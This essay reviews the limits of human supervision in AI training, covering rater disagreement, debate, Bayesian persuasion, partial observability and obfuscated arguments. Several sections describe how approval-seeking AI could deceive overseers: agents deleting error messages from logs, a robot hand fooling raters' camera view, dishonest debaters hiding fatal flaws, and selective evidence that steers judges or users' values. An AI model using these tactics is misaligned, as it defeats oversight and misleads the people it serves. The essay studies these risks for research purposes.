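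Nobody can test whether people would agree about values if they had full information and unlimited time, because nobody has either. Smith's examples show that argument can change values, but ending slavery also took wars and laws, and agreement on some questions doesn't guarantee agreement on all. The cases from Doris and Plakias show that people disagree now, but not that they always would. Developers have to act before this question is settled, and even if everyone would eventually agree, nobody knows on what, so a trainer cannot teach raters the answer in advance.

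The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start from the same probabilities and update them correctly, they cannot hold different probabilities for the same event once those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose two doctors both start out believing there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a week of ibuprofen would make a patient's lithium level unsafe. One has evidence that multiplies the odds by four, which brings her to 50%. The other has separate evidence that halves them, which brings him to 11%. Once they share these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be. Both then multiply the original odds by two (four times one half) and arrive at 33%.

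The theorem is about beliefs, so it doesn't imply that the doctors will agree about what the chatbot should do. Both can accept the 33% and still weigh the patient's safety and freedom differently. Someone who thinks moral claims are true or false might apply the theorem to beliefs about them. But both doctors would then have to start by assigning the same probabilities to moral claims, and people from different moral traditions may not.

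Real raters don't meet the theorem's conditions on factual questions either, but the theorem still suggests a useful check. If two well-informed raters still assign very different probabilities after sharing all their evidence, it's likely that they started from different assumptions or that at least one of them is reasoning badly.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Even if training cannot show which values are right, developers can avoid hiding the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep the scores from each outlook separate. A report could then show that an answer scored 4 with psychiatrists who put safety first and 2 with those who put culture first. An average of 3 would match neither view. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal to act more cautiously or call in a person.

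Reporting results separately for each group requires enough people in each one. Of the 104 raters in the DICES data, only 13 were multiracial, and splitting them further by age and sex would leave almost nobody in some groups. Group labels can also mislead, since people with the same background or outlook often disagree. Even with results for each group, someone still has to decide what the model should say.

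Siththaranjan and colleagues represent disagreement between raters by having the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The developer can then apply a cautious rule, favouring answers whose lowest plausible score is still good. The researchers tested this on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which criterion each rater had used. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. With the cautious rule, the best version did so for 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

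The cautious rule in effect lets whoever likes an answer least veto it. That suits requests for help with a crime, but it could work badly for someone in distress. The safest-looking reply to a suicidal message may be a refusal with a standard disclaimer. Jafari and colleagues note that such a reply can feel dismissive or fail to put the person in touch with help.

Jury learning makes developers choose explicitly whose values count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced it in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as detecting abusive comments. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members belong to groups often targeted for abuse, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. When the researchers asked people who work with online content to choose juries, the juries they chose changed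 14% of the verdicts.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but it doesn't measure whether the new verdicts are better. A developer can pick a jury to get the answer it wants, though others can at least see which jury it picked. The jurors' votes are also only a model's predictions. If a rater has labelled few comments, the model predicts her views partly from those of similar people, so the result may reflect a stereotype of her group instead of what she thinks.

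Personalisation avoids choosing a single standard by giving each user a model suited to their values. *PRISM-X* (2026) explores this with data from Kirk and colleagues, whose participants each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Personalisation suits matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, but is less suitable when an answer affects other people. A model that learns what each user approves of may also learn which users it can mislead, as happened with the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

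### Deliberation and public input

Deliberation lets people change their minds before they vote. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in the UK write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

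This is encouraging because people heard one another's reasons, which they do not when a reward model pools their votes. But the system chose among drafts by predicting which ones members would endorse. Selecting text for approval creates the same pressure that leads to manipulation in RLHF. Members may also have moved towards the group's statement because it was the group's. To distinguish persuasion from conformity, researchers could ask members for their views again in private some months later, and check whether groups that start with the same mix of opinions reach the same conclusion.

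Developers have also asked the public how models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reported surveying more than 1,000 people around the world and comparing their views with its Model Spec. Respondents agreed with most of the Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed. Unlike training raters, this process gives outsiders a say in the rules that raters and AI graders later apply.

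A survey of this size cannot represent everyone who uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI chose both the questions and which objections to accept. Broad agreement with a published document is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can endorse a general principle and still disagree about a particular case. Nearly everyone, including the two doctors who disagreed about the ibuprofen answer, would accept that a chatbot should respect patients' choices and protect their health.

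## What would still go wrong if supervisors reasoned perfectly?

Training in reasoning could at best produce supervisors who had no biases, weighed all evidence correctly and knew exactly how sure to be. They would still disagree about values. They would also still approve some bad answers, because someone else might have chosen the evidence they saw, they might have seen only part of what happened, or a flaw in an argument might take more time to find than anyone has.

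### The case for superjudges

The best hope for training comes from forecasting. Some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, kept this up for years and did even better in teams. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose finding or training "superjudges", people who are similarly good at judging debates between AI systems.

A good judge can reach conclusions that she could not have reached alone. Irving and Askell tried this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. One player tells the truth about which animal it is and the other lies. They draw rectangles to show where an ear or a wall is, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel could settle it. The games were informal, and human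 liars have trouble inventing details quickly, while an AI system might not.

Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out will reward debaters for doing so, while a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward them for confirming it. Debate may therefore improve verdicts when judges are above some threshold of ability and make them worse when judges are below it.

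Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If 101 judges decide independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Near such a threshold, even the modest gains from debiasing training could turn a bad process into a good one. But judges who read the same misleading answer tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them helps much less than it would if their errors were independent.

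Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. It could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many. In one of their informal tests, two experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a lay judge. The judge misunderstood the question, which the honest expert never noticed, and trusted the liar. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

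Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason for optimism in an online discussion with Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI safety. Dai had compared people to machine learning systems, which can work well on familiar inputs and fail badly on others. An image classifier, for example, may mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and are aware of what they know, so they should be able to tell when they don't know enough to judge. Explicit reasoning has also worked in conditions very different from those humans evolved in, whereas classifiers can fail on pictures very similar to the ones they trained on. Shah hoped that training could rid supervisors of such weaknesses, because that would make the technical problem much easier.

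A supervisor who notices that she doesn't understand a question well enough to judge it can decline to approve anything. Irving and Askell believe that inaction is usually a safe fallback, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. On this view, a supervisor doesn't need to understand everything, as long as she recognises what she doesn't understand.

### Arguments that are persuasive and wrong

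Dai replied that some very persuasive arguments are wrong, and that they may mislead explicit reasoning the way altered photographs mislead a classifier. He accepted that people, or perhaps only a few of them, might eventually reason their way to correct judgements if they had enough time and friendly company.

People do have a safeguard, because intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. In a related discussion, another participant gave the example of a grand theory of society in which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age. Someone who can't find the flaw in the theory may still reject it out of horror. But Dai pointed out that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as they do when a person wants the conclusion to be true. He thought the safeguard often works against human persuaders, with exceptions such as cults and conspiracy theories,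 but doubted it would withstand a much more powerful search for arguments that get past it.

If one false argument in 100,000 would fool a careful supervisor, a training process that uses best-of-n sampling to try a million false arguments will almost certainly find one.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. It predicts that their remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' mistakes may also look unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with colleagues' errors less useful. Nobody has measured how common such mistakes are.

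Shah agreed with Dai on balance, though he still thought human reasoning fails less readily than a classifier does. Christiano also accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he disagreed about priorities, and thought he could contribute more by working on AI systems that try to do what their users want.

Christiano also distinguished the supervisors who help to train a system from the users who later ask it for help. A developer can select and train supervisors, and look for methods that tolerate their remaining weaknesses. But the developer cannot replace the users with superjudges, because the system is supposed to help those users get what they want. Users would therefore still be open to persuasion even if the supervisors were perfect.

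### A perfect judge and a clever prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that someone who makes no reasoning errors can still be steered. Their example is a judge who is a perfect Bayesian: she updates her probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time.

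The prosecutor is not allowed to lie or hide anything, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and the judge knows what he chose. She would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty if he ran a perfect test, and would acquit everybody if he did nothing.

He does better with a test that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates some of the innocent. Call the share of innocent people it incriminates q. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

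0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

She convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, which means that 0.7q can be no more than 0.3, so q can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor chooses exactly that. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Test incriminates | Test clears |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so 70 of her verdicts are right. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

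Good reasoning still protects the judge to some extent. If the test incriminated everyone, a judge who believed every incriminating result would convict all 100 people. A perfect Bayesian never convicts more than 60, because at least half of those she convicts have to be guilty.

A supervisor who reasons perfectly could still approve many wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 30% of some hard questions, and the supervisor approves an answer when it is at least as likely to be right as wrong. If training leads the model to give equally convincing evidence for all its right answers and three in seven of its wrong ones, she will approve 60% of its answers, and half of those will be wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time, she would approve everything even without evidence, so a system that only seeks approval gains nothing by helping her tell good answers from bad.

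Training for approval doesn't necessarily find the prosecutor's best strategy, and a real supervisor seldom knows the probabilities. An economist applied the model to persuasive AI in a forum post also called *Bayesian persuasion*. The mathematics requires defining all the possible states of the world, which, according to the post's page, would be practically impossible in most cases.

The judge can do better by committing in advance to a stricter standard. Suppose she announces that she will convict only if guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor can then incriminate only one innocent person in 21, or about 3 of the 70. The judge convicts about 33 people, 30 of whom are guilty, and decides about 97% of all cases correctly. But she has to keep to her rule even when the evidence makes guilt 80% likely and acquitting seems wrong. If no available test can show that guilt is 90% likely,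 she has to acquit everyone, including all the guilty people.

She could also choose the tests herself. Neither remedy is a habit of reasoning, because both change who decides what evidence there will be.

### When silence is evidence

The prosecutor had to report every result, but many persuaders are free to leave out bad ones. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if claims can be checked, a sceptical reader can force such persuaders to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever they withhold.

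Suppose an AI agent has run ten tests on its own program. It can prove how many the program passed, or leave the number out. A supervisor who thinks every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely might treat silence as 5, the average. An agent with 6 or more passes then gains by revealing the number. Silence then implies a number from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, so an agent with 3, 4 or 5 passes gains by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to 2 and then to 1. In the end, only an agent with no passes leaves the number out, so the supervisor can treat silence as 0.

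This only works if the supervisor knows that the tests exist and that the agent has the results. The lay rater can't mark down the ibuprofen answer for omitting the blood test, because he doesn't know there was anything to mention. He also can't assume the worst about every omission, since any answer leaves out almost everything that could be said.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when competition between persuaders helps a decision-maker. Someone who is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and what the persuader wants may not need it. For others, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. This supports debate between AI systems, because a debater who wants the ibuprofen answer to lose has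 a reason to bring up the blood test.

People tend not to be sceptical enough when information is withheld from them. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that players in a simple game disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players who received no information underestimated how likely it was to be unfavourable, unless they had repeated feedback. Practice with feedback might therefore teach raters to ask what an answer has left out, at least in subjects they know.

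Even perfect scepticism doesn't stop the prosecutor from persuading. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting him conceal results doesn't change the outcome, as long as whatever he reveals can be checked. He can choose a test that leaves him uncertain too, and then he has nothing to hide. Similarly, an agent that never runs a revealing test has no bad result to withhold, so the supervisor has to require the test.

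### Raters who see only part of what happened

AI agents increasingly act where nobody is watching. In 2024 Leon Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. Their raters know that their view is incomplete, care about what really happened and are competent to judge it. When they see something, they consider what might have caused it and score it by

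score = sum of (probability of each possible cause × value of that cause)

For example, suppose a rater asks an agent to install a program but sees only the log. A working program is worth 1 to her. A failure with an error message in the log is worth 0. A failure whose error message the agent has deleted is worth −1, because someone may rely on the program. At first, 90% of logs without errors come from working programs, so the rater scores a clean log at

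0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

When an installation fails, the agent now scores 0.8 if it deletes the error and 0 if it does not, so training teaches it to delete errors.

A supervisor who reasoned perfectly would realise that the agent deletes errors from its logs, and would trust clean logs less. Suppose half of all installations fail. As the agent hides more failures, she lowers her score for a clean log, but the score stays above 0 until the agent hides every failure. The agent therefore keeps gaining by deleting errors until all the logs are clean and half of them are false. She then knows that a clean log means a 50% chance of success, but she still can't tell which installations failed.

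Lang and colleagues prove that when training pursues what looks best to such raters at the expense of what is best, the raters overestimate the agent's work more than they would the best possible agent's, underestimate it less, or both. Reducing underestimation can waste effort. In their example, a child who has to vacuum the house follows the parents around and cleans whichever room they are in. The parents see more of the work, but no more of it gets done, and the child is in their way.

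An early RLHF experiment had a similar problem. Raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They could not tell from the camera's angle whether the hand held the ball or was just between the ball and the camera.

By the definitions of the four failures, these raters are ignorant because they lack an observation, and training teaches the agent to manipulate them by exploiting that ignorance. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters believe when they see only part of an event and correcting the reward to account for it. This proposal is still mainly theoretical. A second camera, or a log that the agent cannot edit, would address the cause more directly.

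### Flaws that cost too much to find

A supervisor may also see the whole argument and still be unable to find its flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick calculation proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any such factors can pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without making progress on a problem nobody has solved. Barnes and Christiano do not think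 this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that the quick calculation is much easier than finding the factors. They found no similar reply for the physics questions.

To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues for the claim, shows how it would support his answer, and repeats. If his answer is wrong, ten such claims will include about five false ones. He doesn't know which ones are false, so nobody can catch him lying about a particular step.

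A judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Suppose an argument has 30 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰). At 96% per step, that falls to 29%. To reach the right verdict, the judge has to tell 99% from 96% at every step, and Barnes and Christiano think it is probably unreasonable to expect such confidence from judges.

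Economists' ideal reasoners usually know everything that follows from what they know, so they would immediately spot the flaw in a long argument. No person or computer can work out every such consequence. A supervisor who made no reasoning mistakes would still run out of time to check the argument. She would rightly remain unsure of it, so it would not fool her, but she also could not use an equally long argument that was sound.

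*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. A prover therefore loses if its argument contains an error that nobody can find, whereas under earlier rules it might have won.

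Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. Their method requires the prover's case to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. It therefore rejects a correct argument that depends on very exact probabilities if there is no stable way to make it. Experts can also miss a flaw in their own proof. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and fixed.

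The method also relies on people to correctly answer the small questions at the end of the debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that an oversight procedure must stay safe even when people make systematic errors, because repeating a question removes only random errors.

### Can true statements change a supervisor's values?

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, considers supervisors who, unlike those discussed so far, do not know what they want. Corrigibility here means roughly that an AI system helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums, which he will not have time to look through in full. The valet can change how he divides the money, without saying anything false, by putting a few good or bad pictures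 of one grandnephew on top.

A representative selection of photographs would be fairer, but someone has to decide what it should represent. The billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and could gently get him to admit it. The decision is even harder if the billionaire wants to give the money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes one good. The valet could reasonably mention administrative costs, suffering animals or people in the billionaire's own town, and each topic could lead him to different values.

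Perfect reasoning gives little protection here, because the billionaire makes no mistake about the facts. It is even unclear what would count as a mistake, because persuasion is manipulative if it would have worked just as well for a wrong conclusion, and when someone's values are still unformed, there may be no right conclusion for them. Armstrong concludes that no list of forbidden techniques can be complete, because a sufficiently skilled system could lead people to the same conclusion through a pleasant conversation.

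Christiano replied that the user could ask what the system was trying to achieve. If it admitted wanting the user to hold a certain view, the user could tell it to stop. If it denied this, it would have to keep its story consistent through many further questions, and such lies would be easier to detect than a slanted choice of topics. Armstrong answered that a truthful reply can also mislead. The valet could say, perhaps truthfully, that he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

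Dai raised a case in which no one has bad intentions. An AI system openly tells its user that it has arguments for changing the user's values, and honestly answers every question about them. But it slightly misunderstands moral philosophy, and it has learned to explain things so clearly that its arguments are very convincing. The user adopts a wrong value. If the system then serves the user's new values, nothing corrects either of them, and small errors could add up.

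Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, though he ranked it below getting AI systems to want to help. He also doubted that the problem was special to AI. Compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religious belief have changed people's values over the last few centuries, and nobody asked people whether they approved. He thought it plausible that these changes altered values without approval more than AI will. Dai expected AI to matter more, because AI systems may come to mediate most conversations between people.

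A supervisor could write down her standards before she talks to the system, and ask someone outside the conversation to review any change to them. This would show that her values had changed, but not whether they had improved.

### Bad thinkers or bad surroundings?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about why people believe false things. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam puts much of the blame on epistemic vices, such as closed-mindedness, arrogance and wishful thinking. These are character traits, attitudes and ways of thinking that systematically get in the way of knowledge. One of his examples is Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, who dismissed growing signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Other officers who saw much of the same evidence were more worried, so the evidence alone does not explain his mistake.

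Neil Levy gives a different explanation in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). Nobody can check most of what they believe, so everyone relies on people who seem competent and well-meaning. Someone who rejects climate science may be choosing whom to trust as sensibly as someone who accepts it, but in surroundings where false experts look like real ones. Levy compares this to pollution and thinks cleaning it up would do more good than improving people's characters. He also warns against urging people to work things out for themselves, because non-experts who try often do worse than those who defer to the right experts.

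The evidence on supervision gives each of them some support. In the hospital trial, changing the phishing email made far more difference than training the staff, as Levy would expect. But people who read the same newspaper articles differed enormously in how well they recognised AI text, so the person matters too, though the best readers stood out for their experience more than their good character.

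In RLHF, people and their surroundings also affect each other. One rater's bias toward confident answers shapes the answers that the next rater has to judge, so a flaw in the first rater's reasoning becomes a problem in the second rater's environment.

Cassam's definition also shows how the claim that good habits are enough could become true whatever happened, and so useless to a developer. If a bad habit is one that gets in the way of knowledge and a good habit is one that leads to it, then anyone who was fooled must have lacked a good habit. Cassam avoids this problem because he calls something a vice only if it systematically gets in the way of knowledge, and he does not promise that people without vices will always be right.

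The perfect judge reasons flawlessly and is still wrong about 30 defendants in 100. Choosing the tests is a power the court may not have given her, so even a really good reasoner may be unable to insist on it.

To make the claim testable, a developer has to describe the habits before seeing the results. For example, supervisors might write down the best evidence against each answer, state the probability that their verdict is right, and abstain if it is below 80%. An experiment can then measure how often supervisors with these habits are right. It should include outputs from a model trained on their verdicts, because a habit that works in one setting can fail in another.

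### The price of abstaining

Abstention is the last defence of the view that good habits suffice, since someone who never approves what she cannot judge will never approve a hidden error. The cost depends on what is at stake. Suppose a good answer is worth 10 if she approves it, a bad one does 90 worth of harm, and rejecting an answer is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is good, she should approve it only if

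10p > 90(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 90%. Among answers that are 80% likely to be good, she throws away eight good ones for every two bad ones she stops. With these figures that is the right choice, but it is not free.

Sending answers to an expert avoids some of the loss. If the expert is always right and each check adds a loss of 2, asking is better than approving when p is below about 98% and better than rejecting when p is above 20%. A perfectly calibrated supervisor would therefore send the expert everything in between, which could be most of the answers she reviews. A physician who needs ten minutes per answer can check about 240 in a 40-hour week, far fewer than a chatbot can write in that time.

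If no expert can judge the answer either, waiting may not help. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things such systems could do for them.

Inaction can also do harm. The woman who asked about ibuprofen has a bad back, and if the chatbot declines to answer, she may take the tablets anyway. Irving and Askell acknowledge that a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve one way or the other. Dai describes a computer game that turns out to have evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Shutting it down might be a terrible wrong, but keeping it running could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere, so neither choice is clearly the cautious one.

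If judges must abstain when confused, a debater who cannot win honestly may also be able to exploit that rule by making the question so complicated that the judge gives up. This does little damage when abstaining leaves a dangerous plan on hold, but when it blocks a warning or a repair, the dishonest debater gets the outcome they wanted.

A supervisor can save a file by refusing to let an agent delete it, but a rater who skips a comparison doesn't keep similar answers out of training. The reward model still scores those answers based on whatever it learned from other comparisons, and training uses the scores. A developer who relies on abstention therefore has to record which kinds of question the raters skipped, and keep the model from answering or acting on them until someone can judge the results.
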